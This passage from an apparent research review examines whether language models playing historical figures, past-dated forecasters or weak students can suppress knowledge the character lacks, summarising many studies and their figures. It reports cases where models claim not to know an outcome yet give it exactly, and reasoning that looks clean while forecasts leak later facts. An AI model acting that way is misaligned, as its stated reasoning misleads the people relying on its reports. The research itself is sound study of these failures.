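The results do not show that models "failed to suppress" knowledge. The phrase suggests that a model recognizes, while answering, that the character wouldn't know a fact, but states it anyway. The yes/no question and the exam question come in separate runs, so a model may be able to say that Shakespeare doesn't know Beth Harmon and still not consider this when someone asks about her chess teacher.

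Han and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o both questions in the same conversation. The share of questions about people that it correctly declined rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. This suggests that much of the problem is that the model doesn't consult the boundary of the character's knowledge, as with the prior checks in *TimeChara*. The results on dramatic irony suggest a similar failure. Han and colleagues are cautious about the improvement, because a model that has just denied knowing Beth Harmon may decline the next question just to stay consistent. The reason for the improvement hardly matters to someone who only wants Shakespeare to stay in character, but it matters for explaining what goes wrong inside the model, and it would affect whether the improvement lasts once the conversation has moved on.

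The exam format may also encourage models to pick an answer. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), researchers deleted the correct option from multiple-choice questions and told models that they could answer "none". The 11 models weren't playing a role, but they still chose a wrong option in 12% to 97.5% of cases. GPT-4o's results in *CHARM* are similar. When playing Shakespeare, it usually picked an answer, and usually a false one, which is what one would expect from a model that treats the question as an exam rather than from one that can't hold back a fact. The wording of the correct option also makes it a less natural choice, since Shakespeare would be more likely to ask who Harmon is than to announce that he cannot answer the question.

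However, format alone can't explain GPT-5.5's results, because the model declined nearly all the questions about modern things, which had the same format and the same option to decline. The two kinds of question differ in other ways. "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" addresses Shakespeare directly and has no true answer, since he never owned a smartphone. "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" doesn't mention him, could appear in a quiz, and has a true answer that the model has stored. Han and colleagues take the difference to mean that facts about particular people are harder to suppress. It could also mean that the second question is a weaker reminder that the model is playing someone. Questions about invented people would help separate these explanations, because the model has no facts about them to suppress. The short explanations that the prompt requires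 before each choice could also show whether the model considered what Shakespeare knows.

An exam can also overstate a model's ability. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues asked models to choose between an answer of their own that had scored badly and an authentic answer from the period. Reasoning models rejected their own answer 71% to 84% of the time. They could recognise a better answer than they had produced, so a model that picks "I cannot answer that question" from a list might not decline in a free conversation. Zhang similarly distinguishes tests like *TimeChara* and *CHARM*, whose questions have a correct answer, from the game scenes, which measure what a character says and does of its own accord.

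### Events after the character's death

Bai and colleagues had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, including Oscar Wilde, and asked who was president of the United States at various times. The models answered in their own words.

Without a role, the models named every president correctly. In character, they should have said they didn't know any president who took office after the character's death. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 9.6% of replies, and Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1-nano in less than 3%, compared with 18.7% for the small Llama model. The prompt may have contributed to these low rates, since it told the models to output only the answer.

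Bai and colleagues asked about each of the 30 years before and after the character's death to see whether the models had a boundary but put it in the wrong place. A misplaced boundary would cause a sudden change at the wrong date. Instead, Llama and Claude claimed ignorance gradually more often for later years, and the other two models kept answering across the whole period.

The researchers then examined the Llama and Gemma models with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. When the prompt asked Llama to talk about a person, a probe could detect whether that person was dead with nearly 100% accuracy. When the prompt told Llama to be that person, accuracy levelled off at about 85%. Other probes, trained to detect whether the person was dead or alive in a given year, did worse the closer that year was to the person's death,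 with or without a role. Bai and colleagues conclude that the models do not represent the year of death precisely, which would explain why their characters' ignorance sets in so gradually.

The weaker signal in role-play is harder to interpret. When asked whether they were dead or alive, Llama's characters gave the expected answer, "dead", 88.9% of the time. But Marie Curie could not have known that she was dead or what year she would die, so a Curie who says she is alive is arguably the better portrayal. The model needs the year of her death to determine where her knowledge ends, but must play her as someone who doesn't know it.

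Playing a role also made the models less accurate about dates. A probe that estimated dates in presidents' terms from Llama's internal activity was typically off by 2.6 years without a role and by 10.8 years with one, although it still put events in nearly the right order. Llama's accuracy fell from 100% to 92% on presidents and from 85% to 38.6% on yes/no questions about when artworks were released. Bai and colleagues treat this as a fault because they expect a character to be as accurate as the model on anything before the character's death. That standard is too strict for a faithful portrayal, since Billie Holiday probably couldn't have named every president since 1881. However, accuracy also fell for living celebrities such as Taylor Swift, and nothing suggests that the errors matched what any of these people would have got wrong.

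A stricter prompt included the year of death and an instruction to compare it with the year of the event before answering. With this prompt, characters professed ignorance of events after their deaths more often, by 75.5 percentage points for Llama and 88.4 for Claude. Replies that professed ignorance and then answered anyway, like the one in which Curie asks her husband, became rare. Accuracy on the questions that the characters answered fell by another 6.5 points for Llama and 7.3 for Claude, so the prompt also interfered with some permitted use of knowledge. Bai and colleagues add that some users may want Marilyn Monroe to discuss current politics, in which case a model that always answers is doing what those users asked.

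Newer models do well when the prompt is explicit. Underwood and colleagues include 62 questions that nobody in the character's time could have answered. In one, the model plays the writer of a 1924 radio handbook and is asked about the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s. The prompt tells the model to reply "insufficient information" to such questions. The published scores combine these questions with 172 others on knowledge and inference, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on the combined set. It therefore scored at least about 85% on the unanswerable questions, even if all the points it lost were on those.

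### Opinions about what was still undecided

A model can decline to discuss an antenna more easily than it can be as unsure as people were at the time. For another question in *Chronologic*, it has to give the view of a US Army engineer in 1861 on whether rifled guns will replace the large smooth-bore guns defending the coast. The real engineer thought that rifled guns would play an important part, but didn't consider the matter settled. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote that rifled guns would eventually supersede smooth-bores, which still had a "vital temporary role". Underwood and colleagues rejected this answer because it "knows too much about the future". Someone in 1861 could have held that opinion, and the question itself raises the possibility, so a test for anachronistic facts would find nothing wrong with the answer. It is suspicious because the engineer had no way of justifying such confidence.

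Characters should also hold on to the mistaken beliefs of their time. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this on 15 characters, including Charles Darwin in 1882. They collected false statements that each character would have accepted, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 replies in each character's voice, had the character assert one of these statements, and then objected that many experts disagree. The characters stood by their mistaken beliefs only 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for beliefs of their time that are still considered true.

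Darwin could not have known which of his beliefs would survive, so the difference looks like leakage, although some of it may arise because the beliefs that turned out to be true already had better evidence behind them. The model's internal activity also suggests leakage. Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe that separates true statements from false ones, with the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1. The training moved the characters' mistaken beliefs towards "true" by only 0.05. Prompting alone also changed what the characters said without much change inside the model. The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true, but its readings helped predict which beliefs a character would defend.

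This doesn't contradict the finding by Bai and colleagues that role-play distorts a model's sense of time, because a character can be vague about dates while the model still represents the aether as a mistake. More intensive training, on a written description of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself, had a larger effect. Characters trained this way defended their mistaken beliefs 62% of the time and denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Even so, those beliefs moved only about an eighth of the way towards "true" on the probe.

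## Pretending that it is an earlier year

An economist can test how well a language model forecasts inflation by asking for next year's figure and waiting a year, but a backtest is quicker. In a backtest, the economist asks for the forecast the model would have made at a past date, such as the end of 2015, and compares it with what happened. The model has usually learned what happened, so the prompt also tells it to ignore everything after that date. The model then has to play a forecaster in 2015, much as it had to play the army engineer of 1861.

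*Hindcast* (2026) describes the target as the probability that the model would have given before anyone knew the outcome. Forecasts of events after the model's knowledge cutoff would provide this without any pretending, but the newest models have the latest cutoffs, so few such events have happened yet. Asking the model to pretend that it is an earlier year avoids the wait, but the results can mislead. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts matched existing benchmarks when a prompt placed the model in the past, but its forecasts of the actual future were largely inaccurate and out of date.

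*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes simulated ignorance, in which a model has a piece of information but is told to answer as if it did not, from true ignorance, in which the model never received the information. Dates allow an unusually clean comparison because every model is truly ignorant of what happened after its cutoff. Researchers can therefore test the same model in both states and score its answers against public facts rather than a judge's opinion of how someone like Darwin would have talked. The weakness of this comparison is that each state needs its own questions, since no event can fall both before and after one model's cutoff.

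### The Olympics of 2020

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B that their memory ended on the last day of a given year. They instructed the models to assume that they had never learned anything later, however obvious it seemed. The table shows the models' average success.

| What the model has to set aside | Example | Expected answer | Success |
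|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that changed | Who is the US president? (2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| A newer meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| A consequence of a later event | In what year do the Tokyo Olympics take place? (2018) | 2020 | 19.2% |

A model pretending to be in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, although the pandemic delayed them until 2021. Checking dates doesn't reveal the right answer, because 2020 and 2021 both come after 2018. The model has to recognize that the 2021 date depends on the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention, and then work out what people expected in 2018. It also can't say it doesn't know, as a model playing Shakespeare can when someone mentions a smartphone. The 2020 date was public in 2018, and anyone who followed the Olympics would have given it with confidence.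 Another question asks, from the standpoint of 2015, whether EU citizens will still be able to work freely in the UK in 2021. Most people in 2015 would have said yes, and to give that answer the model has to disregard the Brexit referendum.

The figure for word meanings is based on a lenient test. A definition counted as a success if the instruction moved it any closer to the older meaning, so many successful definitions might still have puzzled a reader of the time. Some of the expected answers about consequences are also doubtful. One question, with a cutoff of 2010, asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. The expected answer is Morocco, which lost the right to host in 2014 after asking for a delay because of Ebola. But African football's governing body did not choose Morocco until January 2011, so a forecaster with only 2010 knowledge would have had to guess. A model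 that confidently gives the expected answer is using later knowledge.

### Reminding the model of the date

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds two short steps to the same instruction. In Self-Recall, the model first writes one sentence stating where its knowledge ends. In Question-Recall, it first writes one sentence giving facts relevant to the question and their years. The paper compares both steps with the familiar request to think step by step.

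The first three columns of results show how often models gave the expected answer to questions about consequences. The last column comes from a new test with 900 wars, battles and other events from the thirteenth century onwards. In that test, Llama had to say whether an event had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event's year.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120b | 900 events (Llama 3.3 70B) |
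|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 50.5% | 39.0% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| With step-by-step thinking | 25.1% | 32.6% | 61.2% | 82.2% |
| With Self-Recall | 64.6% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 81.6% |
| With Question-Recall | 55.1% | 43.6% | 68.9% | 78.2% |
| With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 66.4% | 58.6% | 70.2% | 89.5% |

GPT-4o's success rate with the plain instruction is far higher here than the 14% to 20% that Gao, Zhang and colleagues found, but the figures aren't comparable, because Asai and colleagues used only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, and offered four options instead of two. The differences within the table are more informative. Adding a single sentence about the cutoff raised GPT-4o's success by 14 points, which fits the earlier finding that models often fail to use a boundary they can state.

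A model can state the cutoff and still use later knowledge in its answer. In one example with a cutoff of 2003, the model wrote that its knowledge was limited to before that year, then defined a flash mob as something people often organise through social media or viral emails.

In the test with 900 events, Llama followed the plain instruction somewhat better when the cutoff was further from the event. It correctly denied an event 67.3% of the time when its supposed memory ended just before the year in question, and 74.9% of the time when it ended nine years earlier. With both reminders, it succeeded between 88.9% and 91.0% of the time at every distance. The right answer under a cutoff was always "no", so the test doesn't measure whether Llama could still use the knowledge it was permitted to use.

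### Clean reasoning and leaked forecasts

In a forecast, the only sign of a leak may be a probability that is too close to the truth. To look for such leaks, Li and colleagues asked each of nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, three times. By their account, the outcomes of about 200 questions became known before the earliest model's cutoff, and those of about 275 after the latest model's. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The models therefore had to simulate ignorance of the early outcomes, but should have been truly ignorant of the later ones.

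Li and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. One model put the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by 1 January 2024 at 4%. There was none, so its score was (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016. A ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon did come about a year later, so a forecast of 45% for it scored (0.45 − 1)² ≈ 0.30.

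Without the instruction, the models' error averaged about 0.11 on the early questions and 0.24 on the later ones. If the models had been able to set the outcomes aside, the instruction should have raised their error on the early questions to the level of the later ones. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, with 91% closed on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to suppress what they know about events with heavy news coverage, such as elections.

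Even a slight leak can produce a gap of this size. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a weighted average of the honest forecast and the outcome. With weight w on the outcome, as in Camerer and colleagues' formula, the leak multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)², so a forecast that moves halfway to the outcome loses three quarters of its error. The gap that remained in Li and colleagues' study averages about 0.07. If an honest forecaster would have scored 0.24 on the early questions and the models scored 0.17, then

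(1 − w)² = 0.17 / 0.24 ≈ 0.71, so w ≈ 0.16

If the two sets of questions were equally hard, shifting every forecast by the same proportion, about a sixth of the way towards the outcome, would explain the whole gap. A shift of that size would be too small to notice in a single forecast.

The models' written reasoning rarely reveals it either. Li and colleagues had the models reason before answering and used GPT-4o to search the text for facts from after the cutoff. GPT-4o found none in more than 98% of cases, and in two kinds of check on a sample of 36 texts, people agreed with it 94% of the time. Yet the gap persisted. In the ceasefire example, the model noted that lasting ceasefires within a year are rare and suggested a starting point of 10% to 20%, then arrived at 4%. A careful forecaster might have done the same, and nothing in the passage mentions later events. In another example, a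 model was certain that a country would join NATO in 2023 because the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified its membership. Violations like this are easy to catch but account for little of the problem.

### Whether the later questions were harder

The gap would also appear if the later questions were harder to forecast, so Li and colleagues compared human forecasts on the two sets. In the first two weeks after each question opened, Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the early questions and 0.243 on the later ones. That difference of 0.011 is much smaller than the models' gap, so the later questions were not much harder for people who follow the news.

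However, a model's knowledge goes stale after its training ends because it can't follow the news. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes became known after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did better on the earlier half of these questions than on the later half, by 0.044 to 0.061 points relative to a crowd's forecasts. Staleness could therefore account for much of the remaining gap of 0.07 in Li and colleagues' study, and the comparison with people can't rule this out.

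In their best reply, Li and colleagues compare two models on the same questions, from the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data end in September 2024, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data run to about the end of the year, scored 0.136 (lower is better). The questions were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. DeepSeek-V3.2 also isn't a better forecaster in general, since it scored slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions whose answers neither could know (0.23 against 0.21).

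This answers the objection about difficulty, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3.2 remembered the outcomes. Its training data also covered more of the weeks before each outcome, and an article from November can make an event in December much easier to predict. Li and colleagues reply that both models were equally far in time from the outcomes, but they weren't equally far from the end of their own training data. For a model playing a forecaster at the start of 2023, it hardly matters whether it remembered the outcome or predicted it from later news, because news from November 2024 is as far beyond the character's knowledge as the outcome. The comparison is therefore good evidence of leakage even if it doesn't show what leaked, though it covers only two models and has no margin of error.

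A sudden change at the cutoff would be better evidence that models remember outcomes, because background knowledge fades gradually. Li and colleagues report that error jumped at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Zhang and Stadie looked for such jumps in other models. They found one of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 but no significant jump for GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.6 or DeepSeek-V3.1, although their tests could have missed small leaks.

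The existence of a leak is thus more certain than the 52% figure, which may be too high because of staleness. It may also be too low, because a model that does not know an outcome in 2025 still knows about 2023 and 2024, which a real forecaster at the start of 2023 did not. The Israel–Lebanon question also seems to be in the wrong group. The ceasefire began in November 2024, before the January 2025 cutoff that Li and colleagues list for the model, and the model's reasoning cites a report from that month. Such mistakes would make the later questions look easier and the gap look smaller.

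### When reasoning helps

Findings on whether reasoning helps seem to conflict. In Gao, Zhang and colleagues' study, reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on questions about consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70% to 72% of the time, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model. But in Asai and colleagues' test, asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success rate on such questions. In Li and colleagues' study, the gap under the instruction was larger for reasoning models (0.086) than for the others (0.064), and it was larger for both groups (0.097 and 0.067) when the prompt also asked for written reasoning.

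The facts that the reasoning brings up are probably part of the explanation. Asai and colleagues set a cutoff of 2005 and asked when YouTube launched its Partner Program. A model thinking step by step wrote that the programme began in 2007 and chose that year. The fact was then in its context as well as its weights. Writing down dates helped with the 900 historical events, because a model that has written the year of a battle can compare it with the cutoff and answer no. Reasoning models may be better at making this comparison for events that the question doesn't mention, such as the pandemic, although Gao, Zhang and colleagues didn't examine the reasoning itself.

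The tasks also differ in that the Olympics question has a definite answer, which a model can derive from the four-year cycle. A forecaster has no such answer to work towards, and a model can write a sensible argument for 4% as easily as for 15%. Li and colleagues think reinforcement learning makes this worse because it rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions, but they didn't test this explanation. The difference they found comes from three reasoning models, and their other group includes Gemini 2.5 Flash and two gpt-oss models, which can also reason at length. The reasoning models may just have remembered more outcomes.

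### Prices and growth rates from memory

Leakage is easier to see in economic statistics than in yes-or-no forecasts, because exact figures are hard to predict. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for past US unemployment rates without giving it any data. Its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before its training cutoff and 0.26 points for months after it. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that models also mix the first published figures with later revisions. Even a statistic for a month before the stated date may therefore include revisions published after that date.

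Lopez-Lira and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for economic growth in each quarter from 2011 to 2023. When this rule appeared only in the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation), the model answered for 50 of 51 quarters and was off by 0.05 points on average. It was right 98% of the time about whether growth exceeded 2.5%, compared with 40% for quarters after its real cutoff. When the user's message repeated the rule, the model refused to answer for 38 quarters and was right 69% of the time about the rest. Repeating the rule clearly had an effect, but mostly by producing refusals, and an economist in 2010 would have been willing to make a forecast.

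In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what models say about their knowledge separately from what they can answer. Their questions covered US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Each answer option paired a value with a statement that the model already knew the outcome or that it was making a prediction. The table compares a plain request for a prediction with one that told the model to assume it was the end of the previous month. Guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

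| Model | Said it already knew: plain request | Said it already knew: earlier date | Correct: plain request | Correct: earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

For three of the four models, stating the date removed nearly all claims to know the outcome but didn't change accuracy. Told that it was the last day of 2020, GPT-5 said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021 but predicted $55.51, the exact price. When given a date, GPT-5 was correct 83% of the time for periods its knowledge covered and 39% for later ones. This gap between simulated and true ignorance is much larger than in the Metaculus forecasts, probably because a multiple-choice question about a published figure is close to a memory test.

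The date in the instruction may even prompt the leak, because "It is September 2008" both limits what the model may use and identifies the coming crisis. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave 15 models monthly economic data and asked what markets would do next, with and without the date. In all six models from 2026, adding the date made predictions for crisis months, such as those in late 2008, more pessimistic relative to those for calm years. When Jia attached a false date to the data, the pessimism tended to follow the false date. Jia could test for the effect in three models from 2024, and none showed it.

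Removing the date and the names doesn't reliably solve this. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the opening remarks from companies' earnings calls without names, numbers, places or dates. It still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time, and for Apple it also identified the right quarter in 93% of cases. Date filters on web searches can also fail, because a page with an early date may contain later additions. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) therefore checks search results a second time. Such checks keep later facts out of the context but don't remove those the model learned in training.

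Researchers can, however, check whether a forecast draws on memory. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B whether a company's shares rose or fell on a given day. They provided no news and allowed "unknown" as an answer. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after the company announced a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. In a separate run, the model predicted share prices from headlines. Its predictions worked better for the companies and days it seemed to have memorized, and this advantage disappeared for dates after its training cutoff.

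Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue, with a proof, that no instruction can make a backtest trustworthy. The researcher wants the forecast of a model trained only on data up to 2010, but observes a model trained on later data too and told to ignore anything after 2010. If this model's forecast is right, it may have reasoned well or remembered the outcome, and if it is wrong, it may have made an honest mistake or imitated the mistakes people made in 2010. Every answer it gives is compatible with every forecast the 2010 model might have made, so the researcher can learn nothing about that forecast from the answers alone.

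The proof concerns only the answers. Zhang and Stadie reach a similar result for scores, but they also show how outside information can help. They trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how the events turned out. One such document per question lowered that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 lowered it by 0.063. With a commercial model, researchers have to find a comparable model that lacks the knowledge. Qian and colleagues tried models trained only on dated text, but these were too small to do better than chance.

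## Novices and weak learners

A weak algebra pupil's knowledge has no clear boundary like the date that limits what a forecaster in 2015 can know. She can do some of what a strong pupil can, and may solve one equation but fail at the next. To play her, a model has to reduce its knowledge and ability by roughly the right amount.

Language models that could play novices and weak learners would be useful. Exam boards try out new questions on large numbers of students to find out how hard the questions are, and simulated students would be cheaper. Trainee teachers could practise on simulated pupils before they meet real ones.

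### Exams taken as a weak student

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with real exam-takers on 4,183 questions from four exams. Earlier tests with students had established how hard each question was. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and several from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. They saw each question with its answer and estimated its difficulty. Separately, they took the exams, first without a role and then playing a weak, an average and a strong student.

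| Exam | Estimated against real difficulty (average correlation, 21 models) | GPT-5's score without a role | GPT-5's score as a weak student | GPT-5's score as a strong student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 0.13 | 94.6% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 95.8% | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 97.6% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 92.4% | 91.4% | 92.3% |

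The correlation would be 1 if a model ranked the questions by difficulty in the same order as the students' results did, and about 0 if the two orders were unrelated. GPT-4.1 did best, averaging 0.44 over the four exams, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. When Li and colleagues averaged the estimates that GPT-5 gave with and without roles, its correlation rose to 0.47. They attribute the improvement to random errors cancelling out, not to successful role-play.

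Playing a weak student typically changed a model's score by less than one percentage point, and often raised it. The score fell in only 47 of the 84 combinations of model and exam. On all four exams, GPT-4.1 scored higher as a weak student than without a role.

The study's prompts were a weak test of whether models can suppress their abilities, although The Decoder's news report on it, *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand*, concludes that they can't. For the mathematics exam, the prompt gave the model the role of a student taking the SAT, added "You are a weak student with low-level math proficiency," and asked for a step-by-step answer. It did not mention mistakes or include any real student's work, and a weak student also tries to get the right answer. Li and colleagues deliberately kept the description short to see how the models would interpret it.

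### Children who sound their age

Two earlier studies found that models can play down their abilities. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 wrote the child's lines in 1,296 conversations between a parent and a child aged one to six. Half of the conversations used a task like the one with the moved violin. A boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a cupboard, his mother moves it to a drawer, and the parent asks the child where Maxi will look. Real three-year-olds often fail to see that Maxi doesn't know about the move, but most children answer correctly by four and a half. The simulated children also tended to do better with age, and their sentences became longer and more complex.

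GPT-4 often gave the right answer to the question about Maxi even when it was playing a one-year-old. Milička and colleagues quote one such reply, "Cup-cup! Choco!", as an example of convincing baby talk, but it also appears to name the cupboard, which is the correct answer. In another conversation, the model had a two-year-old say "Cupboard!" and added a note explaining that children of that age may not understand that Maxi missed the move. The note was correct, but "Cupboard!" is the answer of an older child who does understand this.

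Milička and colleagues tested no real children, but compared their results with published research on child development. They also excluded replies such as "I don't know!" or "in the kitchen" when calculating the share of correct answers. The study therefore shows a trend in the right direction, but not that a simulated three-year-old fails as often as a real one. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) objects to the word "downplay" in the study's title, arguing that a model holds nothing back when it simulates beings of different abilities. The correct baby talk suggests that a character can still have abilities it shouldn't.

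The other study, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* by Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), used GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Both models described 196 kinds of car, in about 45 words each, while playing people of different ages. An image-recognition program then tried to match photographs of the cars to the descriptions. It was right about 4% of the time with the descriptions GPT-3.5 wrote as a two-year-old, and 54.9% of the time with those it wrote as a 20-year-old. Vicuna also played a game in which it repeatedly chose between two options with unknown payoffs. As its character's age rose to 20, it earned more and explored less, just as children explore less as they get older. On a large multiple-choice exam, Vicuna scored higher when playing an expert in the subject than when playing an expert in an unrelated field.

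Salewski and colleagues compared these age trends with findings from psychology, but again did not test children on the same tasks. They concede that the models may not represent children's language faithfully.

These models probably avoided the curse of knowledge more because of their tasks than because they were old and weak. GPT-3.5-turbo also took part in the exam study, where its score on SAT mathematics rose from 72.7% without a role to 75.0% as a weak student. A toddler's vocabulary leaves out most of what distinguishes one car from another, so a model that imitates it also reveals less knowledge. An exam answer is a single letter, and simpler wording doesn't make it less correct. Playing a two-year-old is also a much bigger change than playing a weak exam candidate. Vicuna's exam results fit this explanation less well, but Vicuna had to choose an option immediately, whereas the models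 in the exam study worked through each question first.

### Lower scores and real pupils

Models imitate weaker learners less convincingly when they are compared with real pupils. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested 11 models on 489 questions from a national assessment of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. When given no role to play, strong general-purpose models beat the average pupil in every grade. Asking the models to answer like a pupil in a given grade changed their scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil in both mathematics and reading across all grades.

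In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged eight to eleven. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might not always be right, a caveat that the prompts in the exam study had left out. The pupils in the comparison group scored 69% on average. The models scored between 96% and 99%, and the newest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was the furthest off. Random guessing, which averaged 38%, came closer to the spread of the pupils' scores than any model did.

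Balog and Bakken flipped a model's correct answers at random until its average score matched the pupils', but its mistakes were almost unrelated to which questions the pupils found hard. Telling models to play a below-average pupil was unreliable, since one of the two models tested largely ignored the instruction.

A third method limited the information the model could use. The model read the text and wrote down at most four facts, then answered the questions from those facts with the text removed. In a variant, it picked at most two facts for each question. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

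| Who answered | Distance from the pupils' average score | Correlation with how hard pupils found each question |
|---|---|---|
| A second group of real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.90 |
| Model as a fifth-grader, with the whole text | 28.5 points | 0.29 |
| Model with four facts from the text | 3.1 points | 0.30 |
| Model with two facts for each question | 23.8 points | 0.45 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 points | 0.41 |

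With four facts, the model's average score is nearly as close to the pupils' average as that of other pupils. But the model still struggles with different questions than the pupils do, and random guessing better predicts which ones they find hard, probably because questions with several boxes to tick are the hardest both to guess and for the pupils to answer. Choosing the four facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose them, so the improvement came mainly from the amount of information, not from the model reading more like a child.

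### Facts and skills

Balog and Bakken could take the text away because the questions were about that text, but they could not take away the model's ability to read. In a game, deleting the sentence about the glove in the church hides that fact, but the same method cannot remove a skill such as reading or solving equations, because no single sentence contains it.

An exam question from *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much goes into one small skill. Alan's car travels 25 miles on a gallon of gasoline, which costs $4, and he wants to spend $5 less each week. The question asks which equation gives m, the number of miles he should cut, and the answer is

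(4/25)m = 5

An and colleagues trace the solution to six pieces of knowledge in an algebra textbook, including what a variable is, how to convert units, and how to turn each side of a sentence into one side of an equation. Telling a model that its character lacks one of these pieces may not lower the model's score, because the model can often reach the same answer another way.

Someone who lacks a skill will usually still attempt the task, so the character can't just say they don't know. The model has to write attempts that fail about as often as the real person's would. If it solves the problem first, the right answer is already in its context when it writes the character's attempt.

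An and colleagues gave 379 SAT algebra questions to three models, which played five kinds of student. The models scored between 96.8% and 100% in every role, even that of a struggling student with low mastery of most algebra concepts. An and colleagues therefore had a program, rather than the model, decide whether the student succeeds. The program lists 864 pieces of algebra, with the probability that a given student has mastered each one. For every question, it draws at random whether the student manages the pieces that the solution needs. A model then writes an explanation that fits the result.

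The probabilities need some care, because small weaknesses add up. If a student had a 60% chance of managing each of six pieces and any failure spoiled the answer, the chance of success would be

0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05

The full version of the program therefore treats a forgotten definition as less serious than a failed step. Its simulated students scored from 44.1% for the weakest profile to 85.2% for the strongest. An and colleagues chose the mastery probabilities themselves, so these scores show that they can control a simulated student's level but don't show how real students with the same gaps would score.

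A developer can also use a model that actually lacks the skill. *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students* (2026) pairs each student with the model that has the most similar pattern of abilities, and reports less bias than when one model is used for everyone. *PS²* (2026) blends the predictions of a strong model with those of a weak one trained to make students' errors. However, a weak model may not have the same gaps as a weak student. When Li and colleagues ranked questions by how well their 21 models answered them, the correlation with the ranking for students was only 0.13 for the medical exam and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. More than 90% of the models could answer 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest.

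### Pupils for teachers to practise on

Skills beyond the character's level also cause trouble in conversation. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils that the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, developed for training teachers. A teacher who practises explaining subtraction learns little from a pupil who suddenly subtracts correctly. Each pupil had a written profile that listed its knowledge, way of reasoning and misconceptions.

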